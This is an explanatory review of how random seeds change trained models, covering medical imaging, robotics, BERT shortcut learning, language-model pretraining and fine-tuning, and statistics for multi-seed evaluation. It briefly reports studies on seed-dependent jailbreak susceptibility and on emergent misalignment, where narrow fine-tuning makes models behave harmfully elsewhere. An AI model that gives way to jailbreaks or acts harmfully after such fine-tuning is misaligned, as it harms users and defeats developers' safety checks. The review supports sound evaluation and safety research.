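Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, come close to repeating the retinal experiment. They trained a grading model on one public data set with four random seeds and tested it on another without adjustment. They measured performance by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference grades and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.882 on the first data set, with a standard deviation of 0.009, and 0.410 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.057. Resampling the test images gives a standard error of about 0.027 for one model's score on the second data set, so the limited number of test images is unlikely to explain all of the spread across seeds.

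The new data set contained 457 images with disease serious enough for referral. At the default setting, the worst of the four models flagged about 73 of them and the best flagged 160. The best run happened to be the one Boumeshed and colleagues used for their main analysis, so reporting only that run would have made the pipeline look better than it was.

Most of the failure was nevertheless common to all four runs. Average kappa fell by 0.472, about eight times the standard deviation between seeds. Differences in patients, cameras and grading standards may all have contributed. Leaving out a contrast adjustment when processing the new images also lowered one model's kappa by 0.129, more than twice the standard deviation between seeds. Choosing a better seed would have helped a little, but even the best run was unfit for screening.

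Results on other medical tasks are similarly mixed. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* reports five runs of a network that outlines growths in images of the bowel, scored from 0 to 1 by overlap with a reference outline. The standard deviation across runs was 0.005 and 0.006 on two familiar data sets, and 0.014 and 0.020 on two new ones, where average overlap fell from about 0.92 to about 0.75. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* (2026) compares two systems that outline brain tumours, using scans from an African data set. On the tumour core, changing only the detector's seed changed the results as much as switching systems did. On the whole tumour, the seed had a far smaller effect than the choice of system. A single run may therefore be enough to compare two systems on the whole tumour but not on the core.

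Varying the seed may also substitute for introducing other small disturbances. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) injected tiny numerical errors into the training of FastSurfer, a network that divides brain scans into regions. The results varied at least as much as those of the traditional software, FreeSurfer, especially in the cortex. Changing only the seed produced a comparable pattern of variation across brain regions. Developers can therefore get a good indication of how sensitive their pipeline is to rounding errors by varying the seed, which takes much less computation than injecting the errors.

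*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines proofs that no sufficiently small change to a given input can alter a model's output. It finds that models trained with different seeds differ extremely in how much robustness such proofs can establish, and that they also differ in how well the results carry over to test data. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to repeat the proof.

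Many of these studies have too few runs to measure the spread well. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), the standard deviation of an object detector's score on medium-sized objects rose from 0.0030 with three seeds to 0.0245 with five. The retinal study has only four runs. If their scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation of 0.057 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.03 and 0.21.

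### Driving and robotics

Driving studies show how much the choice of test matters. *CLOVER* (2026) trained a driving planner with three seeds, and the scores on a standard benchmark were 94.488, 94.502 and 94.492. This is good evidence that the benchmark result is repeatable, but not that the planners would perform alike on other tests, since the 50 ResNet-50 models also had nearly equal scores on their standard test. *PRISM* (2026) found significant variation in collision rates between repeated runs of its planners, although it made only two runs of each. It compared models mainly by the distance between planned and recorded paths, because that measure varied less. This made the comparison more reliable but less informative about collisions.

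Some losses under shift hardly depend on the seed. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compared planners trained on the original data split, in which some test locations also appear in the training data, with planners trained on a geographic split. For one planner, the original split gave an average advantage of 6.0 points, with a range of 5.4 to 6.6 across the nine pairings of three seeds on each side. For another, the advantage ranged from 2.8 to 4.9 points, so retraining with a new seed would not have removed either planner's loss in unfamiliar places.

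*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trained walking controllers in simulation, with three seeds per method, then tested them on a real robot with modified feet and extra weight, walking on soft ground. Controllers from one common method, which varies the simulator's physical settings during training, collapsed for every seed. A second method gave erratic results that differed between seeds. The paper's own method tracked the target speed steadily for all three seeds. The first result looks like a structural failure and the second like underspecification, although three runs per method are too few to establish either.

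Training runs with different random seeds can produce qualitatively different behaviours. In some runs in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated robot learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation, but on a real robot it needed precise timing and often failed. Other seeds produced behaviour that transferred more reliably.

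*WorldToken* (2026) trained 25 configurations of a robot controller with two seeds each. Relative to the average, prediction error differed by at most 2.3% between the two seeds, while success rates differed by up to 24.8%. The median difference in success rate was only 1.7%, however. Repeated tests of the same model had a median range of 3.4%, so most of the differences in success rate between seeds were too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the trials.

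*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) trained a robot arm to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Four copies of SmolVLA, a pretrained robot-control model, learned from the same 200 human demonstrations with different random seeds. Their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1%. Each copy had ten trials on the real arm, and the numbers of trials in which the arm began to move were 2, 3, 6 and 10. Across all five training-set sizes, results on the arm differed between seeds by more than chance would predict (p = 0.04).

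The held-out test could not detect this because it compares the model's next movement with the demonstrator's, and the demonstrator always moved eventually. Recordings also began with idle frames in which holding still was correct, so a model that tended to stay still scored well on them. Dim light explains little of SmolVLA's trouble. The trials took place in dimmer light than the recordings, but SmolVLA started in 32 of 50 trials in dim light and only slightly more, 36 of 50, in brighter light.

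Another model in the study, Diffusion Policy, had the same fault, but most of its runs shared the cause. Trained on recordings that included the idle frames, it failed to start in 96% of trials. When Cowling cut those frames from the training data, success rose from 5% to 49% in matched comparisons. Some SmolVLA runs, by contrast, already behaved well without a change to the data, and a test from the resting position would have found them.

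Cowling's companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), measured the noise by repeating the ten trials with the same model. The number of successes changed by 2.0 on average, so a difference of one or two between seeds could be noise. ACT, a smaller model that Cowling trained from scratch, varied no more between seeds than expected by chance. The four SmolVLA models trained on 50 demonstrations with different seeds failed to start in 1, 0, 5 and 2 of their ten trials. No seed was consistently better across training-set sizes, so developers have no reason to expect a good seed to stay good after they add more data.

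## Retraining experiments on language models

Developers build most language models in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict hidden or upcoming words in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the pretrained weights for a particular task or style of answer. Both stages involve random choices, but pretraining costs far more, so the first experiments repeated only fine-tuning.

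### Word-overlap shortcuts in BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a network that Google had pretrained to fill in hidden words. They trained the copies on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

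On the standard test, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples on average. At that level of agreement, two equally accurate copies must share more than three quarters of their errors. By this measure, they were more alike than the ResNet-50 image classifiers in the previous section.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This often works on ordinary examples, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. On all pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, so the best and worst copies disagreed on at least half of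 them. Accuracy was reasonably consistent across copies in the other five main categories of HANS.

Random guessing would score 50% on these pairs, so even the best of the 100 runs did not produce a reliable model. The seed mainly affected how strongly each model relied on the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit the data equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this from the same 100 copies. The copies that relied on word overlap and those that used syntax lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Training a copy for longer in small steps is therefore unlikely to turn one kind into the other.

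### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning

All of these copies shared one pretraining run, so the experiment could not show what a new pretraining run would change. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT, with 340 million weights, five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each model 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task.

Two of the tasks tested reliance on gender stereotypes. In one, the models scored how similar two sentences were in meaning, and in the other they identified whom a pronoun referred to. The researchers measured how strongly each model associated various occupations with women or men, and correlated the results with the share of women in those occupations. A correlation of zero means the model's associations do not follow the employment figures.

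On the similarity task, the models' agreement with human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the gender correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On the pronoun task, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models with higher held-out scores did not have reliably weaker or stronger gender correlations (the rank correlations were 0.21 and 0.08). Models could therefore score well without relying strongly on stereotypes, but the pipeline did not prevent such reliance.

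The grouped design shows how much of this variation comes from each stage. The result for fine-tuning run j of pretrained model i can be written as

yᵢⱼ = μ + pᵢ + fᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, pᵢ is the effect of the pretraining run and fᵢⱼ is the effect of the fine-tuning run. Models in the same group share pᵢ, so they differ only through fine-tuning. If pretraining had no effect, the five group averages would differ only by the small amount that fine-tuning leaves after averaging over 20 runs. The F statistic compares the observed differences between group averages with that expected amount. Its value is about 1 if pretraining has no effect, and the share of the variance due to pretraining is roughly

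(F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20).

For the gender correlation, F was 9.66 on the similarity task and 7.91 on the pronoun task, which puts pretraining's share of the variance at about 30% and 26%. For accuracy on the pronoun task, F was 48.98 and the share was about 71%. These estimates are rough because there were only five pretraining runs. Even if both effects are normally distributed, the 30% estimate is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 80%. The data still show that both stages contribute to the variation, so fine-tuning one pretrained model many times would have missed part of it.

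D'Amour and colleagues also repeated McCoy and colleagues' test with these models. Accuracy on the standard inference test stayed within one percentage point and had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on HANS. On another test, which measured social stereotypes and needed no fine-tuning, the overall scores of the five pretrained models spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data. The researchers conclude that a stress-test result describes an individual model and should not be credited to an architecture or learning algorithm without several runs.

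Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, made the same distinction between a model and the procedure behind it, and released 25 pretraining runs of the smaller BERT so that others could study both. They trained five pronoun-resolution systems on top of each run. Accuracy on a gender-bias test was 62.6% ± 1.2 points, but the correlation with occupational gender statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Pretraining contributed a large part of this spread, though training the pronoun-resolution systems also contributed.

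As a remedy, Sellam and colleagues then continued pretraining each model on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.001), with almost no change in accuracy. But the treated models' correlations still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so a treated model from one seed could rely on stereotypes more than an untreated model from another. The experiment is good evidence for adopting the remedy, but it doesn't show that a particular released model has a low correlation.

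### Divergence between generative models

Unlike BERT, which fills in gaps, the models behind chatbots generate text one token at a time. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten pretraining runs of such models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size used different random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches.

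Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally stable across seeds, but individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, the unweighted form of the score used in the retinal grading study. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there until the end. If the models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time.

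Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers in accuracy. Both had sudden spikes in training loss, so developers monitoring training would probably have noticed and could have discarded them. The moderate agreement between runs is harder to detect, because most runs looked normal and scored about equally well.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs at each size to compare the probabilities that models assign to the next token. For two models with probabilities p and q in the same context, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

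KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) × log( p(s) / q(s) ),

where the sum runs over every possible next token s. The result is zero if the models assign identical probabilities and grows as they differ. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text.

The models got better at predicting text throughout training, as measured by test loss, but the similarity between runs rose and fell. For about the first 16 steps, the runs were similar because they had learned almost nothing and assigned nearly equal probability to every token. They became more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is, then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly grew more similar again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

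Runs agreed well on frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, their predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start. As with rare prompts, average loss can hide this disagreement. The disagreement matters more if the deployed model handles specialised vocabulary, such as drug names.

Fehlauer and colleagues note that models that fit the distribution of their training text perfectly would all be the same, which is a reason to expect larger models to converge on familiar text. This reasoning does not apply to prompts that never occur in that distribution. Reizinger and colleagues showed that models with equal loss can behave very differently on such prompts.

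### Whether scale removes the variation

The largest models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied had 410 million weights, and other experiments give mixed evidence on whether larger models vary less between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of the smaller and larger BERT, on the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the noise from the finite test set removed, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. This result comes from fine-tuning on one small data set, so it doesn't show that larger models generally vary more, but it does show that they don't always vary less.

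In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of how scale could first create variation between runs and then reduce it. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Networks with only one layer all failed on the longer sums, despite perfect accuracy on familiar lengths. Runs of somewhat deeper networks split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. As the networks grew further, the share of successful runs rose until most succeeded.

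Researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They gave part of each network new random weights and continued training it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 random seeds. When questions made up 10% of the data, the models with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The average score of these models would have described neither group well. All the models with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or above. Because most of the weights came from the same pretraining run, the experiment does not measure how much models would differ if pretraining were also repeated.

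Models with more than a billion weights still vary between full training runs on some benchmarks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in accuracy among models with 1.3 billion weights trained with eight different seeds. The differences remained substantial when only the starting weights varied. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three ordinary training runs at 3 billion weights differed by up to 1.6 points on a grammar test. The training method under study appeared to lower the score by 0.3 points with one seed and raise it by 0.9 with another.

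The largest published comparison of complete pretraining runs appears to use models with 7 billion weights. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten such models on 210 billion tokens each, varying the starting weights but not the data order. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, the final scores averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they averaged 11.9% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, or about three problems.

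This is good evidence that some benchmark scores are repeatable at that size. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, since the small models in *PolyPythias* also had stable average scores while giving different answers to many individual questions. The runs were also too short for some abilities to appear. All ten models still scored close to chance on the standard multiple-choice format of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-weight model for longer, its score on this test jumped only after about 800 billion tokens. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, seeds varied most near such jumps.

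Scale probably makes models more consistent on text and tasks they have clearly mastered. No published experiment has tested whether it also does so for the largest models on stress tests. Madaan and colleagues' survey of public models included one with 236 billion weights, more than 30 times the size of the models they trained repeatedly.

### Post-training seeds and behaviour

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training, which fine-tunes it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 safety-trained models and found that per-prompt refusal rates correlate at 0.984 between models that share a pretraining run and at 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data. Reusing the seed for a new pretraining run raises the correlation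 only to 0.844, because tiny numerical differences between runs can grow during training. A safety evaluation of one model is therefore strong evidence about others built on the same pretrained weights, but weaker evidence about a model from a new pretraining run.

Pretraining mattered much more here than in D'Amour and colleagues' tests of gender stereotypes, where fine-tuning seemed to account for most of the variation. This may be because the second seed changed different things in the two studies. Fine-tuning BERT for a task usually involves a new classifier with random starting weights, whereas the seed for safety training changed only the order of the examples. Refusal and stereotyping may also become fixed at different stages of training.

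Other behaviour can vary more with the post-training seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models to favour the positions of one US political party to varying degrees, using five sequences of post-training steps and three seeds. The agreement score's typical standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, generally reduced this variation. When reinforcement learning followed, the effect depended on the model and the measure. A developer therefore can't assume that the final model will be stable across seeds because an earlier post-training step gave stable results.

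Seeds also complicate research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights, using several seeds. Only two showed the effect consistently across seeds. The other ten may include models that never showed it as well as models that showed it with only some seeds, so the result does not measure how often the seed decides the outcome. Still, a single fine-tuning run is a poor basis for calling a model susceptible or safe. Larger models were more susceptible, which is a reason not to assume that scale makes fine-tuning safer.

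Ordinary benchmark scores also vary between retraining runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuning runs differed only in their seed, which set the data order and the starting values of the added weights. Scores varied between runs by about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote, which accounts only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. Several of the project's earlier conclusions had rested on differences smaller than this variation.

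In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) recorded which internal features of Qwen3-1.7B tended to be active together, and used the overlap between the strongest such pairs to measure the distance between models. Fine-tuned models were between 0.057 and 0.061 from the original, and two fine-tuning runs with different seeds were between 0.034 and 0.038 from each other. The distance between two repeats was thus more than half the distance between a fine-tuned model and the original. The effect of fine-tuning still clearly exceeded this variation, as it did in a model with 8 billion weights. For preference optimisation, the change from the original was barely larger than the difference between repeats, if at all. These are internal differences, so they do not show that the repeats behaved differently.

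## Statistical analysis of results over several seeds

If two runs score 94.3% and 94.6% on the same 10,000 images, the second model may be slightly better, or the difference may be due to which images happened to be in the test set. For most of the retraining experiments above, we have only the raw spread of scores, which mixes real differences between models with this sampling noise. Developers need to separate the two before they decide how many models to train or which one to release.

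### Lucky seeds on fresh test data

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. He ran the training 60,000 times at each of four lengths: 0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data. Runs of the same length differed only in their random choices. After 64 passes, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. A developer who searched for a good seed could have exceeded 95% accuracy, making over a tenth fewer test errors than the average run.

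To test whether such gains were real, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and scored every model on both. If some seeds produce better models, runs that do well on one half should also do well on the other. After 64 passes, the best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the single best run was no better than average. After four passes, runs that did well on one half did tend to do well on the other. Briefly trained models therefore differ in quality, and further training removes most of the difference.

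### Independent errors and the corrected estimate

This result arises because each test image has its own probability of being classified correctly, and a model's success on one image is almost independent of its success on another. About 36.2% of the fully trained models classified one particular test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of models would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

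Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If the errors are independent in this sense, the variance of the test score between runs is

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n test images. For the fully trained networks this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, against an observed 0.149. Independence between images does not mean that two models make unrelated mistakes. The coins have the same bias in every run, so all the models tend to fail on the same hard images.

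A model that is better overall will be right more often on many images at once, which makes the scores vary more than independent coins would. Jordan proves that this excess gives an unbiased estimate of the distribution-wise variance. With V as the observed variance of the test score between runs, the estimate is

n/(n − 1) × [ V − (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ].

For the fully trained networks, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors would account for 0.145. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation in true accuracy of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points (Jordan's unrounded figures give 0.033), so the models' true accuracies vary far less than their test scores. After only four passes through the training data, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and independent errors would account for 0.22. The same calculation leaves 0.52, so almost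 all of that spread came from differences in true accuracy.

The correction is hard to apply with few runs because it takes the difference between two numbers that may be nearly equal. A variance estimated from ten runs has a standard error of about 47%, whereas the real part of the CIFAR-10 variance was only about 5% of the total. Ten runs can still reveal a large real spread. If scores are roughly normal, an observed standard deviation at least 37% or so above the predicted noise is statistically significant at the 5% level.

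### Predicting the noise from the error rate

For classifiers with two possible answers, Jordan derives a formula that needs no repeated runs. It assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group: among the inputs that 30% of runs would call positive, for example, 30% really are positive. Suppose a share q of runs call an input positive. Under this assumption, the average error on such inputs is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). The variance of a single run's result on one of them is q(1 − q), exactly half the error. If the runs do not differ in true accuracy, averaging over n test examples gives

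variance between runs ≈ error / (2n).

With an error of 5% and 10,000 test examples, the variance is 0.05/20,000 = 0.0000025, so the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.22 points, so a gap of 0.4 points would not be unusual. Jordan checked the formula on 511 ways of splitting the CIFAR-10 categories into two groups, and its predictions closely matched the measured spread (R² = 0.996).

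The calibration assumption also implies that two runs disagree as often as one run is wrong, which developers can check with only two models. The ResNet-50 classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained fail this check on ImageNet, with an error of 24% and a disagreement rate of 16%. A variant of the formula avoids the assumption and covers more than two categories. It replaces the error with the share of test examples on which exactly one of two runs is right. For the ResNet-50 models, this share cannot exceed the 16% disagreement rate, so the predicted standard deviation on 50,000 images is at most 0.13 points. The observed value was 0.1 points, so test-set noise can account for all the spread on clean images.

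### Real differences under distribution shift

Jordan also trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet. Their accuracy averaged 71.0%. He estimated the distribution-wise standard deviation on the standard test and on four other sets of images.

| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 0.034 |
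| ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected to match the originals | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, unusual angles and backgrounds | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 0.257 |

On familiar photographs, a developer who cares only about average accuracy can train once and ignore the seed. On sketches, the true spread in accuracy across seeds was more than seven times as large as on familiar photographs, and a bigger test set would not reduce it. The best and worst of 50 runs on sketches would typically differ by more than a percentage point. The spread on sketches is still small compared with the standard deviation of 2.4 points that D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated images, so the effect of the seed depends heavily on the kind of shift. Jordan leaves open why shifts expose these differences.

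Across seeds, a run's accuracy under one distribution shift usually did little to predict its accuracy under another. For most pairs of image sets, accuracy on one explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on the other. The exception was ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where it explained 14%, probably because both contain many sketch-like images.

Some training is unstable even on familiar data, as Jordan's fine-tuning of the larger BERT showed. Training can also become unstable when the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, is too high. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate implied that doubling the best learning rate increased distribution-wise variance fivefold. Developers would probably have missed this increase if they saw only the raw test scores, whose standard deviation rose from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

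Longer training does not always reduce the variation between seeds. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examined image generators using FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. The spread in FID between seeds was wide throughout training and did not shrink as the models converged.

Models with similar average accuracy can also differ in confidence. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks to separate two CIFAR-10 categories. They found networks that had similar accuracy and disagreed with the rest of the group at similar rates, but one of these was uncertain about noticeably more images.

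*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* found far larger differences between seeds in how often robustness proofs succeeded. The accuracy of ten handwritten-digit classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one size of change to the image, the proofs succeeded for an average of 54.3% of 100 images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between models. Jordan's split test, applied to two halves of 50 images each, gave correlations of at least 0.97, so the differences came from the models rather than the choice of images. Accuracy on P did not reveal these differences, perhaps because the proofs cover altered images that may never occur under P.

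For classifiers that detect frost on Mars, the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31. The paper concludes that a seed that scores well on one test may not score well on new data. But the standard deviation between those models was 5.9 points, and testing on only 100 images could by itself produce a standard deviation of up to 4.9. A low correlation is therefore expected from such a small test, whether or not the models differ.

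### Means, worst runs and tolerance bounds

Researchers usually report the mean and standard deviation over k runs. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by √k, so the mean soon becomes precise, but the estimate of the standard deviation remains rough for longer. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

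Both figures can mislead when a few runs go badly wrong. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion weights scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their mean, 73.8, is not close to any of them. The low-scoring model omitted the requested answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. *The FID Lottery* also found mostly near-identical scores and an occasional bad run when only the data order varied. Reports should therefore list every run, or at least the worst.

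If runs are independent and scores do not tie, the chance that one more run will be worse than all k so far is 1/(k + 1), because each of the k + 1 runs is equally likely to be the worst. After five runs, this chance is about 17%, whatever the distribution of scores.

For a safety requirement, developers may care more about how many runs would fail. Suppose they fix a stress test and a pass mark in advance, and a share p of all the runs that the pipeline could produce would fail. The probability that k independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ᵏ. If that probability is below 5%, k passes in a row are good evidence against so high a failure share. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore

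1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Independent runs, all passing | 95% upper limit on the share of failing runs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Many papers report fewer than five runs, and even five runs without a failure are compatible with a pipeline that fails almost half the time. To bring the upper confidence limit on the failure rate below 5%, developers need 59 runs if none fail and 93 if one fails.

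Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic when they simulate accidents with uncertain inputs. Jyrkama and Pandey, in *Uncertainty, Sample Size and the 95/95 Tolerance Limit*, explain how 59 simulations can yield an upper bound that covers 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that its bounds tend to lie well above the true 95th percentile. On average, the worst of 59 runs falls at about the 98th percentile. That may be acceptable in a safety case, but it makes the worst run a poor estimate of a typical bad run.

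The limit on failing runs holds only if the developers count every run. If they train 70 models, discard 11 that fail and report 59 passes, the 5% limit is false. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in simulated grid worlds, guarded against this by setting the rule for choosing its 30 seeds in a written plan before any run started.

The test also has to be accurate enough that a weak model cannot pass by luck, and the limit applies only to the behaviour and conditions tested. If all 59 runs start from the same pretrained weights, the limit applies only to repeated fine-tuning of those weights, not to a new pretraining run.

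### Which sources to vary

As with the small language models described earlier, varying one kind of random choice can produce about as much spread as varying several together. Across 4,000 fully trained CIFAR-10 runs, Jordan found a standard deviation of 0.158 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when the data order and the random alterations to training images also varied. Two models disagreed on 5.14% of test images when a single starting weight was changed by 0.1%, compared with 5.19% when they used entirely different seeds.

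Varying only the seed does not measure how results would change if developers collected the data again or repeated the search for good training settings. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these effects on five tasks involving images, text and protein fragments. Drawing a new data sample caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as repeating the search. However, each new sample also changed the test set, and a simple model of test-set noise reproduced most of the resulting spread on the classification tasks. The large effect of resampling is therefore weak evidence that the trained models differed.

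Keeping the settings fixed also makes extra runs less informative. If the chosen settings happen to suit the pipeline badly, every run suffers together. Let σ² be the variance of one run's score and ρ the average correlation between runs that share settings. Bouthillier and colleagues show that the variance of the mean over k runs is

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ².

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With ρ = 0.1, a hundred runs are only about as informative as nine independent ones. In the experiments, averaging runs that varied only the starting weights was never more informative than two complete repetitions, regardless of the number of runs. Varying everything except the settings was equivalent to between 2 and 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had its own search for settings.

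The claim should determine what researchers vary between runs. Varying only the seed is enough for a claim about rerunning the pipeline on the same data with the same settings. If a hospital plans to retrain the model on its own patients' data, developers also need to vary the training sample. If another team will tune the model again, the experiment should also repeat the search for settings.

Extra test cases cannot replace extra runs. *Memory or a Clock?* separates four sources of variance: the seed, the difficulty of each test map, the tendency of some seeds to suit some maps, and chance in repeated trials of one model. For nₛ seeds, nₘ maps and nᵣ trials per map, the variance of the average score is

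σ²(seed)/nₛ + σ²(map)/nₘ + σ²(seed × map)/(nₛnₘ) + σ²(trial)/(nₛnₘnᵣ).

More maps or more trials leave the first term unchanged. A developer who has only one trained model can't estimate that term at all.

### False claims of superiority

Researchers often claim that a new method is better after comparing one run of it with one run of a rival. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated the probability that such claims are false, and found it was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of papers on segmentation (outlining structures in an image). The estimate accounts for random variation from the test set but not from the training seed.

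Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the second kind. For segmentation, let SE be the standard error of the difference between methods A and B that comes from the finite test set, and let δ_A and δ_B be their standard deviations between seeds. The total standard error is then

√(SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²).

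More test images reduce SE but leave the other two terms unchanged. If both methods vary by one point between seeds, as Sanchez and colleagues assume, the false-claim probability stays above 5% for any observed lead below about 2.3 points, even with unlimited test data. They estimate that the required lead is above three points for realistic test sets and about four points for segmentation with fewer than 100 cases.

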